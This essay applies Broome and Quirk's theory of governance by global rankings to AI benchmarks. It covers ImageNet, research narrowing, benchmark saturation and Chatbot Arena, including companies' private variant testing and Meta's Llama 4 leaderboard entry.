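# Governance by benchmarking: Broome and Quirk's theory of global rankings, applied to AI benchmarks

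## Broome and Quirk's theory: how a ranking governs

Global benchmarking is the practice of comparing many countries by a standard measure and publishing the result, usually as a ranking, a grade or an index. Credit ratings for governments are an old example, and others include Transparency International's index of perceived corruption and the yearly freedom scores from Freedom House, an American advocacy organisation. The best-known theory comes from *Governing the world at a distance* (2015), by the international relations scholars André Broome and Joel Quirk. They argue that publishing a comparison is a way of governing. A body with no authority over a country can still change what its government does, because a ranking that people take seriously changes what they consider normal or possible and what they give credit for. Broome and Quirk call this indirect power, as distinct from the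 more familiar direct power, in which one actor compels another.

AI researchers use the word "benchmark" differently, to mean a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which they compare models. A leaderboard is a public list of models in order of score. An AI company that advertises its model's place on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena acts much like a government that advertises its rise in a country ranking. But Broome and Quirk wrote about countries, and no published study seems to apply their theory by name to AI models, so extending it to them is an inference.

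Broome and Quirk define benchmarks broadly, to include audits, rankings, indicators, indexes, baselines and targets, so long as these assess performance by a standardised measure. A benchmark can judge conduct (how well a government has met its responsibilities), design (how good its laws and institutions are) or outcomes (how close conditions in the country are to some goal, whoever brought them about), and some judge more than one. By June 2015 Broome and Quirk had collected 205 global benchmarks in a database. There are so many partly because benchmarks are cheap to produce. An organisation can build one from other people's data, without fieldwork or knowledge of local languages, and donors like the press coverage.

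### From a value to a number

People disagree about what counts as freedom, corruption or good government. Broome and Quirk identify four components of the process that turns such values into numbers. These components are not successive stages.

Simplification means dropping context and history in favour of what can be counted in every country. Extrapolation, which goes with it, means filling the gaps where nobody has counted. The Global Slavery Index involves both. Broome and Quirk discuss it in *The politics of numbers* (2015), their introduction to the journal issue in which the theory appeared. The 2014 edition ranked 167 countries. Its publisher, the Walk Free Foundation, advertised an improved method that included random-sample surveys in 19 countries, but the ranking still relied heavily on what Broome and Quirk call "guesstimation". Anne Gallagher, an expert on human trafficking,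 reported serious errors of fact and logic in the result. A reader who sees only that a country ranks 40th cannot tell whether its position is based on a survey or a guess.

Commensuration is the expression of unlike things on one common scale. For example, an index can give a score out of ten to both a police force that takes bribes and a parliament that cannot pass a budget. Anyone can then compare the scores, average them and follow them from year to year. But readers mistake the sameness produced by the measurement for a fact about the countries. Numbers also act as anchors, because people tend to use a figure in circulation as their starting point for thinking about the issue.

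A common scale needs stable categories. The benchmarker (the body that makes and publishes the benchmark) creates them through reification, which means treating a contested idea as a fixed thing that exists everywhere and that a number can measure. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, for instance, include a score for the rule of law. Drawing on the scholar M. A. Thomas, Broome and Quirk point out that a liberal democracy may understand the rule of law as rules that bind the state, while a dictatorship may understand it as citizens obeying the state's orders. Both governments can agree that the rule of law matters, but one number cannot measure both meanings.

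The remaining component, symbolic judgement, is the published verdict of better or worse. It has no legal force of its own and works through embarrassment and unflattering comparison, although lenders, aid donors and diplomats may later impose their own consequences based on it. Broome and Quirk distinguish it from a regulatory judgement, such as a formal finding that a government has broken a treaty, which is more likely to have direct consequences.

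A ranking can have this influence even if its numbers are poor. Nearly all global benchmarks have what Broome and Quirk call a "dodgy data" problem, and many benchmarkers do not disclose their methods. The Fund for Peace, an American think tank, used patented software to rank 178 states by fragility and did not reveal its raw sources. Broome and Quirk attribute the popularity of such benchmarks to demand from governments, donors and campaigners for something that looks like evidence.

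### How the number acts

A ranking can change behaviour even before it is published, because officials who expect a bad grade may act to avoid it. Those who have just received one may act to repair the damage. Sociologists use the term "reactivity" for changes in behaviour that come from being measured or ranked. Officials may fear material harm, such as more expensive credit or the loss of aid, or social harm in the form of shame and peer pressure, often through a watch list or blacklist. Governments that rank well claim credit for their position and use it to resist demands for change, so a ranking can hinder policy change in one country while prompting it in another.

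A ranking's influence often depends less on the benchmarker's own strength than on who else uses the ranking. Broome and Quirk call these users third parties, because they act on the ranking but neither make it nor appear in it. Freedom House is their example of a weak body that others have made influential. It has no money to withhold from a government, and critics have attacked its methods, but its scores are influential because they suit the interests of the US government and various international organisations. In *Politics by Number*, the political scientists Kelley and Simmons (2015) describe how the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, chose its recipients by 17 indicators from outside bodies, including Freedom House, and helped only countries that scored above the median. A poor freedom score could therefore cost a government American aid.

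Broome and Quirk sort global benchmarks into four types, according to who does the ranking.

| Type | Who ranks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statecraft | A national government | The US State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report |
| International governance | An international organisation | The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators |
| Private market governance | A profit-making firm | Credit ratings of governments by Moody's, Standard and Poor's, and Fitch |
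| Transnational advocacy | A campaign group, non-profit think tank or academic | The Fund for Peace's Fragile States Index |

This typology sorts benchmarks by who produces them, not by how they are used, and a benchmark produced by one actor can easily serve another's purposes. States, for example, often try to use an international organisation's indicators as tools of their own foreign policy. Broome and Quirk's database has since adopted a new typology, according to CSGR's *Global Benchmarking* page at the University of Warwick.

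### The Trafficking in Persons Report

The US State Department has published this report every year since 2001, under a law passed in 2000. It sorts governments into tiers. Tier 1 is for those that fully meet the American minimum standards for eliminating human trafficking, Tier 2 for those that fall short but are making significant efforts, and Tier 3 for those that fall short and are not trying hard enough. In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tier 2 and Tier 3. When Broome and Quirk described the scheme, the United States could withhold aid, other than humanitarian and trade-related aid, from a government that failed the standards, and could oppose its requests for loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank.

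Critics have long complained of political bias. Cuba and Venezuela typically did worse than broadly similar countries, American allies with questionable records did better, and the early reports did not cover the United States itself.

To find out whether governments still responded, Kelley and Simmons used worldwide data for 2000 to 2011 to study whether countries made trafficking a crime. They counted a country as having fully criminalised trafficking only if its law covered sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children and prescribed minimum sentences of three to five years. Because a country crosses that threshold only once, they used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient recovers or dies. Among countries that have not yet fully criminalised trafficking, the model estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the chance that a country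 will do so in a given year.

That chance was about 3.6 to 3.9 times as high for countries in the report as for countries outside it. The estimate controls for several other possible explanations, such as whether a country had ratified the United Nations protocol on trafficking and how many of its neighbours had already passed such laws. Countries on the watch list were also more likely to criminalise trafficking, and governments reacted when their grade first fell below the line between acceptable and shameful. Fewer than 10% of countries had made trafficking a crime when the monitoring began, and roughly 70% had done so about a decade later.

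Kelley and Simmons tested whether the State Department had picked out countries that were about to act anyway. Entry to the report depended mainly on how much information existed and how bad the trafficking was (until 2009 the department required reliable evidence of more than 100 cases). Wealth, American aid and trade with the United States did not predict it. The countries that got poor grades tended to have weaker civil liberties and more corruption, which should have made reform less likely. This is good evidence against the objection, but it is incomplete, and Kelley and Simmons say themselves that their statistics cannot settle causation. Nearly every country was in the report by the end of the period, so the comparison with countries outside it relies on the early years. Passing a law against trafficking also does not necessarily reduce the number of victims.

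It is also hard to say how much of the effect was indirect power. A bad grade formally put aid at risk, but because of waivers and existing sanctions it rarely led to new penalties, which favours Broome and Quirk's account. But the ranker was the United States, and governments worry about its displeasure whether or not it grades them. Kelley and Simmons accept this. In their view, indicators use the standing a ranker already has rather than creating power from nothing. In 2004 the Honduran newspaper *El Heraldo* urged the government to do better both because American cooperation was at risk and because the government had a legal and moral duty to act.

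### What the theory does not explain

Broome and Quirk concede that neither material nor social sanctions have consistent or predictable effects. Material sanctions on pariah states have often backfired, and a government that others already shun has little reputation left to lose. Many bad results have no consequences. The theory therefore describes how a ranking can govern but doesn't predict which rankings will. Broome and Quirk list among their open questions why some benchmarks become influential while others attract no attention.

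Broome and Quirk also point out that readers of outcome rankings tend to credit or blame the ranked country alone, overlooking war, colonial history and the actions of other states. Iraq, for example, scores badly on many benchmarks, and they ask how much of that is the responsibility of Iraqis. Rich Western countries, which cluster near the top of many rankings, get too much credit as a result. Ranking a country also does little to improve its results if the government blamed for them has no means of fixing the problem.

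### Doing Business

Broome, Homolar and Kranke (2017) took the criticism further in *Bad science*, which examined the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. The ranking compared the regulation of small and medium-sized firms in 190 countries. The Bank asked more than 12,500 legal experts and business consultants about ten topics, such as paying taxes and getting electricity. In the 2017 edition, New Zealand scored 99.96 out of 100 for starting a business, which took one procedure and half a day. The Central African Republic, where it took ten procedures and 22 days, scored 31.36.

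Countries scored better if they had fewer rules and rules that cost less to follow. Before the 2008 edition, they also scored better if employers could dismiss workers easily. Broome and colleagues object that this scoring presents a free-market view of the economy as if it were a measurement. They are questioning its construct validity, which is how far a test measures the quality it claims to measure. They raise the same objection to an index of restrictions on foreign investment from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. China had the second-worst score on that index in 2014, the year it became the world's largest recipient of foreign investment. This doesn't refute the index, which covers written rules and not flows of money, but it casts some doubt on the assumption that open rules attract investment.

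Converting scores into ranks adds another distortion because it can exaggerate the differences between countries. The ten best-placed members of the G20 group of large economies had overall Doing Business scores from 84.07 to 72.29, a spread of less than 12 points, but their ranks ran from 5th to 47th.

Governments cared about the ranks anyway. In May 2012 Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia, then 120th, should reach 50th place by 2015 and 20th by 2018. It was 51st in the 2016 edition and 40th in the next. According to Broome and colleagues, the government achieved this through selective reforms in the areas the indicators covered. A rise of 80 places in five years is strong evidence that the ranking shaped policy, but much weaker evidence that Russia had become an easy place to do business.

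In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) looked for the effect worldwide rather than only in Russia. The World Bank had no explicit mandate over business regulation, and for the first few years it published its data without ranks. They found that reforms sped up with the publication of the rankings, and that governments chose reforms strategically to improve their position. This evidence is correlational, so to get closer to a cause they ran an experiment that varied the information professional investors saw. The ranking affected how the investors judged opportunities. This supports the part of Broome and Quirk's theory that concerns third parties, since officials who believed that investors read the ranking were right. In India, Narendra Modi's government used the Bank's tactics on its own bureaucrats around the country. The Bank had expected something of the kind, and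 a 2005 staff report noted that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

Governments cared so much about their rank in Doing Business that there was reason to tamper with it. The World Bank discontinued the report in September 2021, after reports of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership.

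### Is this "disciplinary power"?

Later glosses on the theory sometimes use this phrase, but Broome and Quirk do not use it in the article. They write of "indirect" power and of "productive" power, meaning power that shapes how actors understand themselves and their situation. The phrase is still a reasonable reading, because they draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of governmentality, which is rule that works by shaping what people regard as appropriate and normal, so that they largely steer themselves. Foucault also wrote about discipline, in which people who know that someone may be watching start to police their own conduct. Kelley and Simmons cite him on this point when they suggest that governments under regular monitoring may internalise the standard. Broome and colleagues then write of "disciplinary dynamics" in their account of indirect power.

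The evidence does not fully support the term "discipline", which in Foucault's sense implies that those being watched come to accept the standard as their own. Putin's decree might reflect that, or it might reflect a government that wanted foreign investment and looked for the easiest way to rise in a ranking. Kelley and Simmons leave open whether monitoring changes officials' minds or only their routines. Broome and Quirk are also cautious about governmentality. Most work on it concerns rule within one country, and they find it less useful for explaining how particular organisations use benchmarks to pursue their own agendas.

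### Ranking countries on AI

At least one paper connects this literature to AI. *Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023) cites Broome and Quirk and examines what the publishers of seven global indices treat as good AI policy. Four were established measures of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital, which their publishers had begun to promote as guides to the "AI revolution". The other three were new and specific to AI: the Government AI Readiness Index, the Global Cities AI Readiness Index and the Global AI Index.

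He found surprisingly little about AI in them. Only three of the 42 indicators in the Government AI Readiness Index dealt specifically with AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many highly valued AI start-ups it had, and how many AI research papers its researchers had published. The cities index had no such indicator. The Global AI Index was the exception. Its publisher took 72% of the data from companies, including LinkedIn's numbers of AI engineers and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The other publishers mostly reused figures that bodies such as the World Bank, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum already had. In Broome and Quirk's terms this is reification, because the publishers turned "AI readiness" into a thing with a score, even though much of that score reflected economic competitiveness.

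Erkkilä concludes that the rankings frame AI policy as a race for talent and data. He studied how publishers build the indices, not how governments responded, so he did not test whether the rankings affect policy. His most telling case is about ethics. In 2020 Oxford Insights, the firm behind the Government AI Readiness Index, tried out a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom, which were among the leaders in the main ranking, did poorly on it. The firm said that many of the values involved were hard to quantify and that global data were scarce, and it left those values out of the 2021 ranking.

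## ImageNet and what researchers choose to work on

AI researchers were ranking their own models long before the country indices that Erkkilä studied appeared. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first published in 2009. From 2010 its makers used part of the collection to run a yearly contest, in which teams wrote software to name the object in a picture. If any AI benchmark has steered research the way country rankings steer governments, it is probably ImageNet.

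### The contest

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the contest. They collected images from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to check what each one showed. The 2012 edition had 1,431,167 annotated images in 1,000 categories, while PASCAL VOC, the older contest they used as a model, had 20. They drew the first 1,000 categories at random from ImageNet's much longer list of nouns, then removed the obscure ones. In later years they dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach", which has no clear edges in an image, and added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder. Teams trained their models on the published images and labels, then ran them on separate test images whose labels the organisers kept secret.

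Each picture had one official label, and a model could offer five guesses. The score, called the top-5 error rate, was the share of test pictures for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that a model called AlexNet beat its competitors on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points in 2012. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. AlexNet was a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units whose connections adjust during training. Its design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics cards, which were built for video games. Broome and Quirk's complaint about misplaced credit could apply here too, because the ranking showed a better model when much of the gain came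 from the hardware.

### From seeing to a rank

Broome and Quirk did not write about ImageNet, but the four components of their theory fit it well. Human sight involves judging distance, following movement and noticing what is out of place, but the contest's classification task kept only the naming of objects and accepted one name per picture. This simplification meant that plausible answers could be marked wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have several plausible labels. ImageNet involved little of the guesswork that fills gaps in the Global Slavery Index, since people had checked the pictures and the organisers discarded labels on which the checkers disagreed.

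Commensuration came with the error rate, which counted all mistakes as equal. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that predicts miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. One that predicts standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign gets none, although all its predictions make sense for a dog on a street. Reification followed when researchers treated the error rate as a measure of progress in computer vision. The symbolic judgement was the rank, which brought a team a reputation and perhaps an invitation to present at a workshop.

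Models' ranks on ImageNet held up better than their scores. When the computer scientist Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. The order also held on other image collections, including ImageNot, which was designed to be unlike ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is decent evidence of which of two models classifies images better, but poor evidence of how often either will be wrong elsewhere. In Doing Business, the ranks were more misleading than the scores. Publishers of country rankings also can't run a check like Recht's, because they can't collect a new set of countries.

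### How the shared test became the norm

Researchers were comparing methods on shared data long before ImageNet. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the practice to Bell Labs around 1960, where Bill Highleyman and a colleague collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. A handwriting recognition method with a published accuracy of 78.4% scored only 19.6% on these characters. Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who asked, and other laboratories adopted it despite his warning that it was an incomplete and temporary standard.

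DARPA, the US military's research agency, later tied funding to shared tests. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes a scheme that a DARPA manager proposed in 1985, after years of disappointing results from AI. Teams would compete to transcribe speech recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. One researcher complained that the process was "like being in first grade again". In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model surprised everyone by narrowly beating a system of hand-written rules, and a year later it won easily.

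Such contests spread to other branches of AI and to other sponsors, including Netflix, which offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. Eventually a record score became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the major machine learning venues. DARPA had used grants to make researchers compete, and they kept competing without DARPA because their colleagues took the results seriously. In Broome and Quirk's terms, direct power became indirect power. This link to their theory is an inference, as Koch and Peterson build on the sociology of science.

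### Signs of narrowing

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how much researchers concentrate on the same datasets. They used data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and results, to follow 133 tasks, such as face recognition, from 2015 to 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is the average difference in use between pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. A value of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they use only one.

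After controlling for the size and age of each task, they found that the Gini coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, close to the 0.63 for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Many researchers also used datasets designed for other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images, for example, used a dataset designed for that purpose. The trend towards concentration was weaker in language processing.

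Koch and colleagues point out that some crowding onto the same datasets is healthy, because results are comparable only if researchers use the same test. They suggest that a few institutions may be shaping the research agenda through their datasets, but say they did not test this.

Koch and Peterson make the stronger claim that benchmarking led to a "monoculture", in which nearly everyone builds ever-larger neural networks. They combined interviews and archives with a count of papers on different methods from 1993 to 2018. The number of papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number on rival methods stayed roughly flat even though the field was growing fast. They explain this partly by career incentives. If a contribution counts only when it beats the best score, the safest plan for a researcher is to make small improvements to the current best method. This reactivity is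 much like that of governments that chose reforms to suit the Doing Business indicators. However, Koch and Peterson also think the field's rapid progress owed a great deal to benchmarking.

### Recent evidence

In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) weighted each language-model benchmark by its citations and GitHub stars, then divided that weight among its authors' institutions. The top three of 424 institutions held nearly half of the total weight. The leading institution held about 31%, whereas the most prolific model developer had produced about 17% of the models in the sample.

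These figures are rough because a language model supplied the authors' affiliations and the researchers did not merge different names for the same institution. They also give a Gini coefficient of 0.89 in one place and 0.675 in another. They found no statistically significant change in concentration over time.

To look for causes, Cebrian and colleagues ran a simulation of 10,000 steps. At each step a newcomer either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one, strongly preferring popular benchmarks and somewhat avoiding overused ones. Without new benchmarks, one test came to dominate. Adding even a few new ones ended that dominance, while a stronger aversion to overused tests made little difference. But the simulation assumes that popular benchmarks attract more users, so it cannot show that this happens in reality. It also fits poorly with their own data, in which many new benchmarks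 have appeared since 2021 without a clear fall in concentration, perhaps because the same few institutions keep producing the popular ones.

Counts like these don't show why a researcher picks a test. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer scientists how they use language model leaderboards. All three who worked on language processing said that peer reviewers expect a comparison with the best-scoring models. One had been asked why a study had not used a larger model, which an academic budget could not have covered. The two researchers in human-computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on the advice of peers, and five had barely heard of leaderboards. All eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

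Eight interviews can show that such pressure exists and how it reaches people, but not how common it is. With one to three people per field, a difference between fields could easily be chance. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts, six of the eight participants were students, and all described their own behaviour. Still, the interviews suggest that reviewers play a role like that of the aid agencies and investors that give country rankings their influence, except that reviewers are usually competitors in the same field.

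### Benchmarks or computing power?

In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks steer research at three levels: who takes part, what they work on and which ideas survive. Competing for top scores takes computing power and engineers, which keeps out people who have neither. Those who compete find it safer to refine a method than to replace it, because a new one has to match methods that others have spent years tuning. Researchers may also abandon an idea that scores badly now before anyone discovers what it is good for.

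Lotfi and colleagues use machine translation as one of their examples. Statistical systems, which learn from existing translations which words and phrases tend to correspond, dominated for decades. Researchers had tried neural networks by 1997, but these became competitive only around 2014, after computing power, data and training methods had improved. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that selection by benchmark can delay this kind of change. The example supports their conclusion less strongly than they suggest, because neural translation may have been worse on the computers of 1997, in which case the scores were accurate. They also acknowledge that benchmarks eventually showed that neural translation worked.

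Many researchers looked down on neural networks before 2012, and the ImageNet benchmark overturned that opinion. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to embrace neural networks. The statistician David Donoho, whose defence Lotfi and colleagues discuss, credits the speed of progress to shared data, shared code and open contests, which let researchers easily compare results and build on them. Recht replies that the field fixates on goals it can approach through small improvements in a score and ignores other goals.

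In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks but still defends them. "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning," he writes. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test data away. They put it online and tuned their models against it for years, yet the rankings held up. Hardt does not have the same confidence in benchmarks for language models, because nobody outside the developer knows how much a model saw in training that resembles the test. Many newer benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

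The timing suggests that benchmarks were not the only reason the field narrowed. DARPA's contests began in 1987, and for the next 25 years researchers competing on accuracy worked on a wide range of methods. The field narrowed after 2012, with training on graphics cards, very large datasets and heavy investment by companies such as Google and Facebook. Koch and Peterson emphasize these causes, and Lotfi and colleagues concede that industry's role, the cost of computing and agreement on methods that work contributed.

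But computing power would have brought less prestige under a different scoring rule. A table of accuracy scores leaves out how much data or electricity a model needed and whether anyone can explain its answers. Early machine learning papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so an author could get credit for a model that learned from few examples. Koch and Peterson report that accuracy-only tables have largely replaced these curves. The most plausible reading is that hardware and money made large neural networks the most accurate models, while benchmarks made accuracy almost the only thing worth competing on. No one has measured how much each contributed.

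### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, the best methods now get about 99.87% right. According to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the ImageNet contest ended in 2017, two years after the error rate fell below 4%. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty language-model benchmarks in which saturation was the norm, and add that models had largely saturated the leading benchmarks by mid-2026. Researchers usually respond by making harder tests.

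Country indexes, such as the State Department's trafficking report, last longer than AI benchmarks because their publishers want to compare every country, including the worst, and most governments change slowly. A country can still get the maximum score on a single indicator, as New Zealand nearly did for starting a business. AI researchers, by contrast, care mainly about the best models, whose scores bunch together first.

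AI benchmarks are replaced more often than country rankings, which matters for Broome and Quirk's theory. In 2012 Putin could set a target for Russia's rank in 2018 because he could expect the ranking still to exist. A six-year target on an AI benchmark would make little sense. The maker of an AI benchmark therefore has less time to build influence like Freedom House's, and has to win attention again with each new test. The habit of judging models by test scores has lasted much longer than any of the tests. Frequent replacement also gives those being ranked more say over which tests count, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks AI companies highlight serve market positioning more than science.

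## Chatbot Arena and the scores AI companies publish

Since 2023, AI companies have probably watched Chatbot Arena more closely than any other ranking. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in April of that year. It has no fixed set of questions. A visitor to the site types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Ratings are relative, so there is no maximum score, and the ranking doesn't saturate as ImageNet did. The project became LMArena in September 2024 and Arena in early 2026.

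### From votes to ratings

The simplest ranking would list models by the share of votes they win, but that would reward a model for facing weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method common in sport and online games. It gives every model a rating and looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes so far. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

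P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins only about 52%.

The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, by using their results against shared opponents. But it assumes that voters' requests stay roughly the same over time, and they have changed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that leaves the site keeps a rating based on the old mix of requests. Of the 243 public models in the study, 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the operator's code listed only 47 as retired. When the researchers simulated four models and withdrew one halfway through, the final ranking changed.

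Voters choose the answer they like better, which The Next Web (2026) distinguishes from the answer that is factually correct. Software developers are overrepresented among the voters, and the questions reflect their interests. In one set of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy doubted the ranking. He considered Claude 3.5 among the best models for daily work, but it ranked much lower.

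### Why private testing pays

A company can put several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under code names, see how each one rates, and publish only the version it likes best. Singh and colleagues looked for this practice in data covering 2 million votes and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. They found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to one launch, and 10 from Google. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few votes.

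Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true rating of 1300. Each measured rating has an independent standard error of 10 points, so it falls within 10 points of the true rating about two times in three. The ten measurements average about 1300, but the highest will be about 15 points too high on average, because the company is picking the variant whose rating was most inflated by chance. With 27 variants the expected inflation is about 20 points, while a rival that submits one model gets none on average.

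A 15-point lead means about 2 extra votes in 100, which no customer would notice, but it can move a model several places. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Chatbot Arena, one scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The ranks in Doing Business exaggerated small differences in much the same way.

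The operator, LMArena, argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap between them was noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it keeps the better of two results. LMArena's case is stronger on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in one place that their simulation produced a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another that it produced about 50 points from twenty. The result depends almost entirely on the spread of the simulated ratings, which they chose. A gain of 100 points from ten equally good variants would require a standard error of about 65 points, far more than the margins in their own test.

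LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes come in. In the hypothetical case above, the 15-point bonus would indeed halve once the published model had collected as many new votes as old ones. But a company announces its rank on launch day, before most of those votes are cast. LMArena also argues that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the variants really differ and "better" means better liked by Arena's voters.

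The two sides also disagree about favouritism. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could use it. It also says it helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025. Even if the policy is open to everyone, it favours companies that can afford to build 27 variants.

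### What the data is worth

Taking part also gives a company data, because its models receive the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the study had put them at under 9%. The figures differ mostly because the study counted fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. Together the two groups come to 38.6%.

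To test how useful the data is, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. They compared each copy with a Meta model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
|---|---|---|
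| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard differs from Arena because a language model, rather than people, picks the winners. Singh and colleagues had used ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's (a correlation of 98.6%), though that match across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that a company could gain a lot from the data, but it doesn't show that any company did. Some of the gain may be useful, because training on people's requests should make a model better at answering them.

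### Llama 4

The clearest case of a company adapting to the ranking came in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, placed above OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. But voters had seen a different version of Maverick from the one the public could download. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said that Meta had interpreted its rules differently from what it expected, and should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version and promised to change its rules.

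Meta's launch announcement had called the entry an experimental chat version, so the company had disclosed the difference, though a reader could easily miss it. But in a January 2026 interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

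Meta built one model for the ranking and gave its users another, which is reactivity in Broome and Quirk's terms. Meta went further than Russia did with its selective reforms for Doing Business, because Russia did change some of the rules that real firms had to follow.

### Who uses the ranking, and who owns it

Singh and colleagues say that Arena greatly influences the press, the industry and academic researchers. The Next Web reports that AI companies consult it before releases and product decisions, and that business customers want an outside opinion on which model to trust. AI Directory, summarising reporting by TechCrunch, adds that the rankings can affect funding and the timing of launches. In Broome and Quirk's theory, third-party users like these give a ranking its influence. But the evidence about them is thin, and consists mostly of journalists' descriptions. Doshi and colleagues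 tested whether a Doing Business rank changes an investor's judgement, but no published experiment seems to have done the same for Arena.

Private testing can also publicize a model. Google tested an image model on the site under the code name "Nano-Banana", and Arena later promoted the released model under that name.

LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month at a valuation of $600 million. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. The Next Web reported that by June 2026 these sales were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year. That October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The former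 university project now belongs with the credit rating agencies in Broome and Quirk's typology, under private market governance. It has a similar conflict of interest, because it sells services to companies whose products it ranks.

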